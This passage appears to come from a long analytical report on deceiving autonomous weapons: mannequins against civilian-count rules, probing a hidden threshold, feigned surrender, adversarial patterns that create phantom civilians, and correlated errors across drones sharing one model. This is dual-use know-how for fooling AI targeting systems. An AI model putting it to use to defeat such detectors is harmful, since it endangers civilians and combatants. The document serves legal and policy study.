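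The battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017 shows what happens when attackers do not see the civilians near their target. The UN human rights office accused Islamic State of forcing thousands of families to move with its fighters as shields. Islamic State's media blamed civilian deaths on the coalition's bombs. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft bombed a house in the al-Jadida district to kill two snipers, and at least 105 civilians died. The US military concluded that neither the coalition nor its Iraqi allies had known about the people inside, and that explosives planted by Islamic State had brought the building down. Survivors disputed the claim about the explosives. Humans made this mistake, but a detector viewing the same roof would not have detected the civilians inside either.

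Israel and Hamas each accuse the other of using civilians as cover in Gaza. Israel says Hamas puts fighters, tunnels and weapons in and under homes, schools and hospitals so that the civilians there will protect them. Hamas denies using civilians as shields. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, found rockets in its own vacant schools in 2014, which is independent evidence for some of the placement. Intent is harder to prove because the territory is so crowded. An army that fights near civilians without meaning to use them as cover may still breach a separate duty to keep its forces away from them where feasible.

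The allegations against Israel are mostly that soldiers sent people ahead of them. In May 2025 the Associated Press published accounts from Palestinians and Israeli soldiers who said troops had forced Palestinians to enter buildings and tunnels first, to check for explosives or gunmen. The Israeli military says it forbids this and investigates reports of it.

Software helps to choose targets in Gaza, but there is no public evidence that either side placed civilians to influence the software. A tunnel under a hospital protects the people inside it because of how commanders, lawyers and foreign governments judge an attack on the hospital.

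### A weapon that counts to three

Suppose an autonomous weapon holds fire if it counts more than three civilians near its target. If two civilians and two dummies are near one target, it counts four and holds fire. If four civilians are near another target but the weapon detects only two, it attacks, even though more people are at risk there.

Chance makes this worse. If the weapon recognises each human figure as a civilian with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it reaches a count of four this often:

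| Figures near the target | Chance that the weapon holds fire |
|---|---|
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 6 | 90% |
| 7 | 97% |

A weapon programmed to spare any group of four will attack a group of four real people 59% of the time. Seven mannequins that look as convincing as real people would give a fighter almost complete protection, even with no civilians nearby. The calculation also overstates the weapon's reliability because it assumes the weapon misses each person independently, when it would miss everyone in a cellar at once.

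Keeping the limit secret helps only a little. If it could be anything from 0 to 15, a deceiver who varies the number of dummies and watches what the weapon attacks can find it in four observations, since each one can halve the possibilities. Detection errors would slow him down, but he doesn't need the exact figure because he can put out plenty of dummies.

The rule is also a crude version of proportionality, since three civilian deaths may be far too many when the target is one motorcycle. Wood imagines a headquarters so important that as many as twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A weapon that adjusted its limit to the target's value would follow the law more closely, but a deceiver could then exploit its estimate of that value as well as its count of civilians.

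Removing the rule would put real civilians at risk. Suppose the weapon counts more than three civilians at each of 100 targets, but at 60 of them the civilians are dummies, while the other 40 have five real people each. The rule makes the deployer give up 60 targets he could have attacked without harming anybody, but removing it would endanger 200 people. Raising the limit to ten would leave most families unprotected, and the deceiver would only have to buy more mannequins.

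One argument for leaving the weapon somewhat easy to fool is that a fighter whose mannequins work has less reason to force real people to stand beside his gun. If the deployer trains the detector to recognise every mannequin, only real people will still work as shields. Nobody has tested whether fighters would respond this way, and some would use both mannequins and real people.

### Fighters who look like civilians

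Additional Protocol I requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while they prepare for one. If the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, they must at least carry their arms openly. Wood argues that in a war between regular armies, a machine can often distinguish people by their uniforms, and he thinks existing software can do this. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that telling soldiers from civilians is an unsolved problem. The two claims are compatible, because matching a uniform is much easier than working out who someone is without one.

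Wood thinks that when nobody wears a uniform and nobody is shooting, a human cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians either. Under the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, so both a soldier and an autonomous weapon should wait until someone takes a direct part in the fighting. For a cautious autonomous weapon, Wood reduces the test largely to whether the person is armed and whether he is using his weapon in a way that makes him a lawful target, for example by pointing it at friendly troops.

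A weapon that follows this test would spare most civilians, but also any fighter who hides his rifle under his coat. It would also overlook the people Wood lists as hard cases, such as lookouts, porters and those who call in mortar fire by phone. A soldier who has patrolled the same street for months may notice a stranger, or that the children have gone indoors. He can stop the stranger and ask where he lives. But he also gets tired and frightened, and may shoot a farmer whose spade looks like a rifle.

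Machines can make that last mistake too. In Wood's headquarters example, the attacker can use either a bomb that would kill everyone inside or a small armed drone that mistakes brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The attacker expects the drone to kill three to five civilians, fewer than the bomb would, and Wood considers using the drone lawful. His argument assumes that the attacker knows the error rate in advance, but an enemy who learns of the weakness can change that rate by changing what the civilians carry.

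Late in 2025, Ukrainian commanders said that Russian soldiers dressed as civilians were infiltrating Pokrovsk, where some residents remained. Russian officials have made similar accusations against Ukrainian troops since 2022. The disguise had to fool infantry and drone pilots, and neither side has said that it was meant to fool a machine detector. According to Wood, both armies have also used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults because they were short of equipment. These vehicles make recognition harder for soldiers and machines even when nobody intends to deceive.

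Opponents of autonomous weapons have suggested that a fighter could kneel to pass for a child, or that a unit could disguise itself as a funeral. A man 1.75 metres tall is about 1.3 metres tall when he kneels, roughly the height of an eight-year-old. Software that judged age by height alone might classify him as a child. A soldier would recognise him as a man, and so would a detector trained to use faces, proportions or gait. Moving far on his knees would also be slow and painful.

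The funeral disguise is more worrying because it is easier to make convincing. A coffin and a slow column of people in dark clothes could match a real funeral in every visible feature. A soldier could ask local people whether anyone had died and whether the road led to a cemetery, while a detector has only the picture. But a pilot watching the same video would have little more to go on, and he too should hold fire if in doubt.

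In another example from the same critics, an army gives its tanks the heat signature of buses. The deployer notices that tanks are getting through and adds the bus signature to the target profile, so the weapon starts attacking real buses. If a road carries 200 buses for every disguised tank, and the weapon is as likely to attack any given bus as any given tank, then 200 of every 201 attacks hit buses. The disguise protects the tanks for a short time, and bus passengers suffer most of the harm. The deployer could avoid this by looking for another feature that distinguishes the tanks from buses, but a deployer in a hurry might just add the bus signature.

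### Recognising surrender

Article 41 of the Protocol protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) assumes that some weapons will distinguish military from civilian objects well, but argues that recognizing surrender would still be hard for them.

Part of his argument is that surrender is hard for a machine to recognise. A machine might find a soldier by detecting a warm body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun, but to recognise surrender it has to detect that the soldier has dropped the gun, left cover and raised his hands. This objection was stronger in 2015, when computer vision was much worse. Software can now recognise raised arms in a clear view, although smoke, darkness and distance still make this difficult.

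The rest of the argument has held up better. Signals of surrender vary between armies and kinds of unit, so Sparrow thinks that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent. People may also pretend to surrender. A weapon that always spared people with raised hands would be easy to exploit, because fighters could put up their hands whenever it approached and pick up their rifles after it left.

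A weapon that cannot take prisoners complicates this further, because nobody may come to collect a person who surrenders to a flying machine. Sparrow thinks that person would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time if no troops are near enough to capture him. Forces using such weapons might then suspect every surrender to a machine and ignore the sincere ones.

Wood replies that the law does not require anyone to read minds. The person surrendering has to make his intention clear, and the usual gestures also leave him unable to fight. A machine can check whether he has laid down his rifle and raised his hands. Wood points to South Korean sentry systems whose makers claim the systems recognise several signs of surrender. In the easiest case, where one man stands in the open with empty hands, this answers the argument that machines cannot recognise intentions.

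Real surrenders are often less clear-cut. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, quote the official commentary on the Protocol, which says that a surprised soldier may surrender by raising his arms even though he is still carrying weapons. A program that recognized surrender only when a soldier's hands were empty would kill him. They also find that states disagree about the white flag, which traditionally signals only a request to talk. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, three British soldiers died after they went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. Some Argentine soldiers had apparently raised a white flag, and others may have fired without knowing about it.

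Feigned surrender has killed soldiers too. In at least two ambushes in Iraq in 2003, according to Jasutis and colleagues, Iraqis, some in civilian clothes, pretended to surrender and then fired on the US Marines who approached. American troops afterwards became far more likely to shoot Iraqi soldiers who did not behave exactly as expected. Sri Lanka's army chief said in 2001 that his troops took so few prisoners because Tamil Tiger rebels hid suicide bombers among people surrendering. His claim also excused the army for shooting people who might have surrendered, so it is weak evidence of how often the rebels used this tactic.

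A machine has an advantage here. Let $\phi$ be the chance that a surrender is false, $C$ the cost of believing a false one, and $H$ the harm of killing someone who has truly surrendered. Holding fire does less expected harm than attacking if

$$\phi < \frac{H}{H+C}.$$

If being deceived would kill a soldier, and we value that soldier's life equally with the prisoner's, the limit is 0.5. If it would only destroy a robot valued at one ninety-ninth of a life, the limit rises to 0.99. The law does not let soldiers decide this way, but the calculation shows why a deployer can give a robot more trusting instructions than frightened infantry would follow. The advantage shrinks if the people the robot spares are likely to kill someone later.

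Sparrow offers three possible standards for how good a machine would have to be, but doesn't choose among them. It might have to match what soldiers actually achieve, or what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort. The strictest is near perfection, on the grounds that someone who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all.

In practice, humans can perform poorly. In one case from the Iraq war described by Jasutis and colleagues, the crew of an American Apache helicopter recognised that two insurgents wanted to surrender and reported it. A military lawyer advised that people could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. Jasutis and colleagues cite an expert who called the advice "dogmatic and wrong".

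Sparrow also considers ways around the problem. A human could approve each attack, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous and would fail when jamming cut the link. Soldiers could carry radio beacons that signal surrender, but insurgents would be unlikely to have them, and a soldier who lost his could not surrender unless the weapon also recognised ordinary gestures. Sparrow thinks the most promising option is to use such weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to signal, for instance against submarines.

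Sparrow thinks the time between launch and impact matters for weapons that still cannot recognise surrender. Some torpedoes can travel for about 40 minutes. If a ship surrenders in that time and the torpedo sinks it anyway, he calls this a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired had checked the target. But when a weapon searches a wide area for hours, no human has checked whether the particular people it attacks have surrendered. Sparrow suggests that using such a weapon may come close to ordering that there be no survivors, which the law forbids.

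Wood takes a more permissive view, partly because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman in a trench has to notice that the man in front of him is unconscious. The crew of a fast aircraft often can't, and the law doesn't ban aircraft for that reason. But whether this comparison excuses a commander depends on what else he could have used. If he could have sent a weapon with a live video link and chose one without it, he is partly responsible for his own ignorance.

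Injury raises the same problem with fewer signals. Someone who is unconscious or too badly hurt to defend himself is protected without having to do anything, but a wounded man who keeps shooting is not. Lying still proves little, because soldiers also play dead. A thermal camera can show that a body is warm, but so is the body of a man who died a few minutes ago. A soldier can call out, or approach while a colleague covers him. A small drone might circle to check whether the man moves, but its battery limits how long it can wait.

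### Surrendering to drones and robots in Ukraine

Soldiers have been surrendering to unmanned aircraft since at least 1991, when Iraqi troops on an island near Kuwait City signalled to an American Pioneer drone. Jasutis and colleagues describe the procedure Ukraine later developed for this. A Russian soldier calls a hotline and is told where to go. He waits there for a drone, makes sure it can see him and raises his hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to accept, then leads him slowly to Ukrainian troops. If he loses sight of the drone, he waits for another. Ukrainian operators fly the drones, so a person still has to recognise the surrender. The procedure also removes much of the ambiguity, because the soldier has already said by phone that he intends to surrender.

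Soldiers later surrendered to armed ground robots too. Adevărul's *Trei soldați ruși s-au predat în fața unui robot de luptă ucrainean* (2026) reports that Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade used aerial drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. A video that circulated in January 2026 showed three Russians walking out with raised hands to a robot armed with a machine gun. DevDroid, the Ukrainian company that made the robot, told Business Insider that there had been other such surrenders.

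Of these cases, the January robot comes closest to machine recognition. Tangermann (2026), in *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot*, says that the model uses AI to identify targets autonomously, but the video cannot show whether the software or a person recognised the surrender and decided to hold fire. According to Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*, DevDroid's head of research and development, Oleg Fedorishin, suspected that Ukrainian soldiers were nearby and that aerial drones were helping. He was guessing, because the army does not give manufacturers full details of its operations. He also said that if a surrendering soldier set off a grenade, it would only destroy some metal.

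The largest reported case is Operation Vivaldi, the recapture of Nove. Kyiv claims it captured more than 250 Russian troops (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). Ukraine had dropped robots behind Russian lines and sent in "Trojan" armoured personnel carriers packed with explosives. People controlled the robots remotely, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026).

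Almost all of these accounts come from Ukraine, which wants more Russians to surrender and has reason to publicise successes. They show that soldiers will surrender to a machine when they expect a person to be watching through its camera. It's unclear from them how often drones attacked people who were trying to surrender, and the people best able to report such failures may be dead. None of the accounts describes a Russian soldier feigning surrender to exploit a program's rules.

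### Civilians who exist only in the software

A deceiver could also try to make the software detect civilians where there are none. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik imagines an adversarial pattern that makes a surveillance system see dozens of civilians around a military target. The attacker concludes that the expected harm would be excessive and holds fire. In another scenario, soldiers wear patterned sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify them as ICRC staff, so they can walk up and destroy it.

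Nobody appears to have demonstrated either trick against a weapon. Producing false detections is plausible on a computer, since the patches that failed in the Mojave had produced false detections on themselves in digital tests. But a convincing crowd would need many false detections that stayed in place as the camera moved, and a pattern on sunglasses would look tiny at any useful distance. Mannequins in civilian clothes seem easier and would also fool some people.

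Kwik leaves open whether phantom civilians legally count as human shields. The wording of Article 51(7) suggests that they do not, because it forbids using the presence or movements of civilians, and here there are none. On that reading, the trick might be an ordinary ruse that does not directly endanger anyone. It could still do harm later if the attacker stopped trusting his system's detections of real crowds. The sunglasses raise the separate question of whether misleading a machine can be perfidy.

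The same technique could make civilians look like fighters. The Lieber Institute article opens with a fictional massacre, based on the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier misidentified as a rifle. An enemy hands out turtle figurines at a market, and the occupying army's automatic sentry guns shoot dozens of villagers who carry them home. The public outcry forces the army to withdraw the guns, as the enemy intended. Kwik says this could happen today. The turtle experiment doesn't show that, because it tested a classifier on a turtle in plain view, while a sentry gun would have to detect a small figurine in someone's hand from much further away.

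A guard watching the villagers would see that they were carrying toys, and an officer watching the raw video would see that there was no crowd. But if the officer's screen showed only a map with the words "24 civilians", he would have no reason to doubt the count, and the trick would deceive him as well as the software.

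## How do a machine's limits differ from a soldier's?

A trick that fools one autonomous weapon will probably fool every other weapon running the same software, but one soldier may see through a trick that fools another. A soldier can also suspect a trick and ask somebody about it, which a detector can't do. But soldiers get tired and frightened, and they have killed civilians and their own comrades when nobody was trying to deceive them. Soldiers and machines therefore differ in what misleads them, how their errors spread, and how fast anyone corrects those errors.

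### What misleads a detector, a soldier or both

| Trick | Does it mislead a detector? | Does it mislead a soldier? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somersaults or a cardboard box | Yes, with narrow training | Probably not | Recollection of one trial |
| Computed pattern on clothes, up to about 9 m away | Usually | No, he still sees a person | Simulation and small physical tests |
| Zebra stripes on a truck | Possibly | No | Expert opinion |
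| Dummy launcher or tank | Probably | Often | War, mostly against people |
| Fighter in civilian clothes | Probably | Often | War, against people |
| Net over a vehicle with a warm engine | Not with a thermal camera | Yes, with the naked eye | Physics |

The net misleads the soldier but not the machine because the soldier lacks a thermal camera. If he has one, he will notice the warm engine too. People sometimes credit a machine with superior recognition when it has a better sensor, or a soldier with better judgement when he has a closer view. A fair comparison would give both the same picture, as vision scientists do in the laboratory.

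### Do people and machines make the same visual mistakes?

People can often guess how a misled machine will label an image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people, using images that other researchers had made to fool classifiers. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers and asked them to guess those answers.

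| Images | Choice offered | People who beat chance | Images on which people beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Same patterns | One of 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Same patterns, with the question "What is this?" | One of 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| Coloured static | Which of 8 images fits a label | 81% | 100% |
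| Altered handwritten digits | Which other digit | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with a small patch in the corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 3D objects with misleading textures | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

In the first experiment, people chose the machine's label 74% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Beating chance is a low standard, and the machine's label was always among the options they were shown. A drone pilot watching video has no list of 48 labels to choose from.

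*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes the result, finding that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the experimenters controlled the choice of images, the labels on offer and the method of making the images, agreement fell to near chance. It is therefore risky to assume that a soldier could look at a painted truck and predict how the software will classify it.

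Zhou and Firestone also distinguished between thinking that a cloud looks like a dog and thinking that it is a dog, and this distinction survives the criticism. The classifiers in their experiments could not express the difference because they had to pick the best-fitting label. A soldier in front of a plywood launcher can likewise notice that it resembles a real one and still conclude that it is plywood, whereas a detector has only a score for the resemblance.

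People are worse at resisting adversarial images when they have almost no time to look. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs of cats, dogs, spiders, snakes, broccoli and cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random black and white patterns to keep people from studying the afterimage. The participants then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

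The researchers had altered some of the photographs so that ten networks, which first blurred each image roughly as the human eye does, would mislabel them. The alterations were visible but generally did not change what people saw when they had unlimited time. Two other networks, which had not been used to compute the alterations, were fooled between 57% and 89% of the time. The altered photographs also fooled people more often than unaltered ones did. For cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on the altered pictures.

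Elsayed and colleagues also added the same alterations upside down, to check whether they simply made pictures harder to see. Upside down, the alterations changed the networks' answers in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Of the same 35 people, 22 did worse when the alteration was the right way up. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the label that the alteration favoured more often than chance. The effect was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

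Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that subtler changes influence people too. The 2018 paper's seven authors all worked on this one, so it is more a continuation by the same group than an independent check. Such changes can also make a network mistake an elephant for a clock, and influencing a person's judgement is a much weaker effect than that.

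So a soldier's resistance to computed patterns seems to depend partly on having time for a second look. Even in the last moments of an attack, a drone pilot usually has seconds to look, many times longer than the participants had, so the experiment gives no reason to think a patterned truck would fool him.

Two observers can also have the same accuracy and make quite different mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* measures this with a quantity called error consistency. If two observers are right with probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on a share

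$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

of the images. If the share on which this happens is actually $c_{\text{obs}}$, their error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Error consistency measures how far the mistakes of two observers, human or machine, coincide. A value of 0 means that they coincide no more than chance predicts, and 1 means that both observers fail on exactly the same images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that convolutional networks, the usual design for vision at the time, were highly consistent with one another whatever their architecture, but little more consistent with people than chance predicts.

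The consequences for a weapon are easy to calculate. Suppose two observers each miss 20% of the trucks. The share that both miss is

$$0.2^2 + \kappa \times 0.2 \times 0.8.$$

With $\kappa = 0$ they both miss the same 4%, and with $\kappa = 0.5$ they both miss the same 12%. A person watching the same video therefore catches many of a detector's misses even if he is no more accurate than the detector. A second drone with a similar network catches fewer, and one with an identical network and the same view catches none.

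Later networks have come closer to matching people's accuracy than their pattern of errors. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and Mitzkus, 2021) compared people with networks trained on between one million and one billion images, using 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, though people saw each picture only briefly. Networks and people still made mistakes on different images. More training data often reduced this difference, but a substantial gap remained.

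*LAION-C* (2025) tested networks and people on distortions that were probably absent from the networks' training data. People still beat most networks on images broken into a mosaic or filled with digital glitches, but the best networks matched or slightly surpassed people. Networks were typically better than people when something covered part of the object or when the brightness was odd. These results weaken any general claim that machines fail on the unfamiliar while people cope. They are less relevant to deception, because an enemy would look for the one change that does the most harm rather than distort images at random, and because the best networks in such tests are often too large for a cheap drone.

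### Tanks in the snow

Armies have published little about how well their software identifies targets compared with their own people. The best-known figures concern Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in drone and satellite images. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%.

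Snow hides part of a vehicle and changes how the ground looks, so a drop in the share of tanks found is unsurprising for software trained mostly on other landscapes. But the report did not give the human figure for snow, so it is unclear how much of the drop was specific to the machine. It also gave no false alarm rate, so the share of tanks found is little evidence of how well the detector worked.

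The figures are outdated because they describe an early 2024 version of the software, but no later comparison of the same kind appears to be public. General vision models have improved a lot since then, so the gap in clear weather has probably shrunk or closed, though that is a guess about a military system from civilian results.

Even the old figures don't make the software worthless. If people and Maven missed tanks independently of each other, the two together would find

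$$1 - 0.16 \times 0.40 = 93.6\%$$

of them, against 84% for people alone, provided that people also search the raw images.

### Context and suspicion

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computer reported that the United States had launched missiles, eventually counting five. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. He doubted the warning because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He later said he had not been certain.

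His reasoning about the number can be written as a calculation. Let the odds of an attack on a given night be 1 to 10,000, and suppose the system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. All these figures are invented. If every real attack triggers a warning, the warning raises the odds to

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1/1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10},$$

or a probability of about 9%. If only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, and five is no odder a number for a false alarm than any other, the odds fall back to about 1 in 1,000.

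A computer could do this sum faster than Petrov, but somebody would have had to program it beforehand with how an American attack was likely to begin. Petrov used knowledge that the designers had not put into the system. A soldier does the same when he wonders why a launcher is standing in the open. If he is unsure, he can radio the next unit or send somebody to look.

Expectations can also mislead people when the machine is right. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was descending to attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) points out that the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. A rule of trusting people over instruments would have failed in this case, although it would have worked in 1983.

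Expectations also affect what people notice in ordinary viewing. Elsayed and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miguel Eckstein and others, which found that people searching a scene often miss an object that is far too big for its surroundings, while deep networks do not. People save time by searching for things of the size they expect. This is one of the few known visual errors that people make and networks don't, but an army would struggle to use it for camouflage.

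Machines have also become better at using context. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared machine and human descriptions of scenes, some of which showed complex social behaviour. Older models described the social scenes poorly, but descriptions from recent multimodal models, which process both images and text, scored about as well as the top-ranked human ones. The scoring relied partly on software based on Gemini and GPT, so models were used to grade models, and the comparison didn't test scenes staged to mislead them. Still, the old objection that a machine can't tell a funeral from an assault no longer holds for every machine, though it holds much better for a small detector that only draws boxes and labels them "person".

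A pilot who has wasted drones on mannequins may hesitate to attack a living soldier. A detector that has been fooled by mannequins treats the next motionless man the same way as before, until someone retrains it or changes its threshold. A bluff meant to make the enemy hesitate can therefore fail against an autonomous weapon even if it would work on a soldier.

### Speed, fatigue and fear

Trabucco and Heller complain in *Beyond the Ban* that lawyers examine machines' limits closely and mostly ignore soldiers' limits. They collect evidence that noise, heat, lack of sleep, time pressure and the threat of harm make soldiers worse at the tasks that recognition depends on. A tank gunner has to identify targets, operate his gun and listen to his commander at the same time, and each task takes attention from the others.

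Some of Trabucco and Heller's figures are less damning of soldiers than they look. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost, or 77%. But these percentages are shares of losses, not rates of error. Iraq's forces destroyed only eight vehicles; had they destroyed 80, the same 27 mistakes would have made up 25% of the losses. Trabucco and Heller also cite an estimate that misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. That is better evidence that the problem is serious, but it also doesn't show how many identifications the soldiers got right.

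Several errors led American soldiers in Afghanistan to attack a group of people cutting grass, although nobody had tried to deceive them. Insurgents had attacked in the area before, so the soldiers inferred that the group was hostile. They took the figures for men because they saw no headscarves, which the women were using to carry the grass, and they mistook metal sickles for guns. They killed one person and injured four, all between 6 and 17 years old.

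Laboratory experiments support this. Trabucco and Heller cite one in which people holding a gun were more likely to think others were holding guns too. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, cites experiments in which participants who had to decide quickly whether to shoot mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns just after seeing a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress. Pressing a button in a laboratory is much less frightening than meeting an armed stranger, so the size of the bias could be quite different in combat.

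Trained people can also misidentify targets that they check by eye. In 1994, the pilots of two American F-15 fighters flew close to two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

Machines avoid some of a soldier's limits. A detector applies the same weights in its tenth hour as in its first, and it doesn't fire to save its own life. But noise and heat can still affect it, although Trabucco and Heller call autonomous weapons impervious to both. Electrical noise degrades images, and on a hot day the ground can be as warm as the vehicle standing on it, which leaves a thermal camera little to detect. A detector can also be biased. If most of the trucks in its training images were military, it may learn to favour that label, much as a nervous gunner expects an enemy. This bias is easier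 to measure in a detector than in a soldier, because engineers can test the detector repeatedly on the same images.

An autonomous weapon's speed helps both the side using it and an enemy trying to deceive it. Schmitt and Thurnher expect combat to become too fast for people to direct. If they are right, a side that insists on human decisions may lose engagements. But when a weapon attacks within a second of recognising a target, nobody has time to notice that the target is wrong.

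### How errors spread

Suppose a trick has a 10% chance of fooling each of 100 soldiers, and their errors are independent. It will fool 10 of them on average. The chance that it fools more than 20 is less than one in a thousand, and the chance that it fools all 100 is practically zero.

If 100 weapons share one model and the trick has a 0.1 chance of defeating it, the average number of failures is still 10. But in this simple case the trick works against either all of the weapons or none of them, so there is a 10% chance that all 100 fail together. A commander who can cope with losing 10 attacks may be unable to cope with losing all 100, and 100 sentry guns that make the same mistake about civilians could cause a massacre.

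Real cases lie between these extremes. If the errors of any two observers have correlation $\rho$, the typical spread around the average, the standard deviation, is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]},$$

where $n$ is the number of observers and $p$ the chance of fooling each. The correlation also determines how much a deceiver learns from a success. Once he has fooled one observer, his chance of fooling another is $p + \rho(1-p)$.

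| Correlation between errors | Average number fooled, of 100 | Standard deviation | Chance of fooling a second observer after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 19% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 100% |

The last column may matter most in practice. Combatants who get a painted truck past one drone have good reason to paint the whole convoy the same way, whereas getting it past one soldier tells them little about how the next will react.

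Laboratory results support the idea that models share failures. The networks in *Beyond accuracy* made similar errors, as did the classifiers that Alcorn and colleagues tested on unusual poses. Even so, 100 drones running the same model will rarely behave identically, because angle, distance and light differ for each one. Nobody has published a case of an enemy's trick defeating a whole fleet of autonomous weapons at once. The danger is a fairly safe inference from how software works.

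Soldiers' errors are also correlated, because soldiers share training, briefings and rumours. The table shows that a correlation of only 0.1 more than triples the spread. In NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, for example, crews mostly stayed above about 15,000 feet to keep out of reach of Serbian air defences, so they all had much the same poor view. Serbian troops set out dummy guns made of logs and old truck wheels. According to Newsweek in 2000, they also protected a bridge by stretching plastic sheeting across the river nearby to look like a second bridge, which NATO bombed many times.

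The damage counts are still disputed. At the end of the war, the US military said NATO had destroyed about 120 Serbian tanks. After its own review in September 1999, NATO put the number of tanks successfully struck at 93. Newsweek then reported that a US Air Force team searching on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks. The gap does not measure how many bombs fell on decoys, because crews can miss or report the same tank twice, and Serbian troops could tow a damaged tank away before anyone counted it. Whichever count is closest to the truth, hundreds of trained people with time to study photographs made similar mistakes for weeks.

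### How errors get corrected

A soldier can learn about a new trick from one sentence on the radio, such as a warning that trucks with zebra stripes are Russian. A recognition model may need 1,000 pictures of the stripes to learn the same thing, and a corrected model can take six months, according to Schuyler Moore of US Central Command. Ukrainian developers presumably work much faster because they have fresh footage and are close to the enemy, but they have published no figures.

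A corrected model improves every weapon that receives it as soon as it is installed. A warning to soldiers spreads unevenly, since some never hear it or forget it, and new recruits have to be taught it. The total harm depends on how many observers a trick fools and for how long. If the same number of trucks passes each day, a trick that fools every drone for 5 days does as much damage as one that fools a tenth of the soldiers for 50 days.

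Soldiers may also overcorrect after being deceived. After the false surrenders in Iraq in 2003, American troops became quicker to shoot people who might really have been surrendering. Retraining a detector to reject dummies can similarly make it reject real trucks. Engineers can check for this by testing the new version on thousands of recorded examples before they deploy it, but commanders can't test a platoon that way before it goes back on patrol.

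NATO's crews could bomb a plastic bridge repeatedly because nobody was beside it to tell them it was fake. When an autonomous drone attacks without a radio link, there isn't even a crew who might later wonder whether the target had looked odd.

### Is the soldier the right standard?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that deception strengthens the case for banning them. Because no person checks each attack, a deception may stay hidden until the weapon has struck. The weapon's sensors can also react to things that people don't notice, such as very high-pitched sounds or a few meaningless dots in an image. But a person may sense that something is wrong, as Petrov did. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) make a related case for keeping a person in control as a "fail-safe". They accept that autonomous weapons might one day do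 better than conscientious soldiers on average, but worry that the weapons would still make rare, disastrous errors that a person would never make.

Image-recognition software mistook a school bus for an ostrich after researchers slightly altered a digital image. Such results have been much harder to obtain outdoors, and the deceptions known to have worked in war have mostly worked on people. So there is little evidence that patterns invisible to people will soon cause weapons to attack school buses. But a machine can also be fooled by a visible disguise that a person would notice. Marines hid under a cardboard box to approach a robot undetected, and a person watching the robot's video would probably have noticed the box.

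Petrov's case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. People remember him because he was right, but a single success does not show how often other officers in his position would have made the same choice. The *Vincennes* crew also had reasons for doubt and did not act on them in time.

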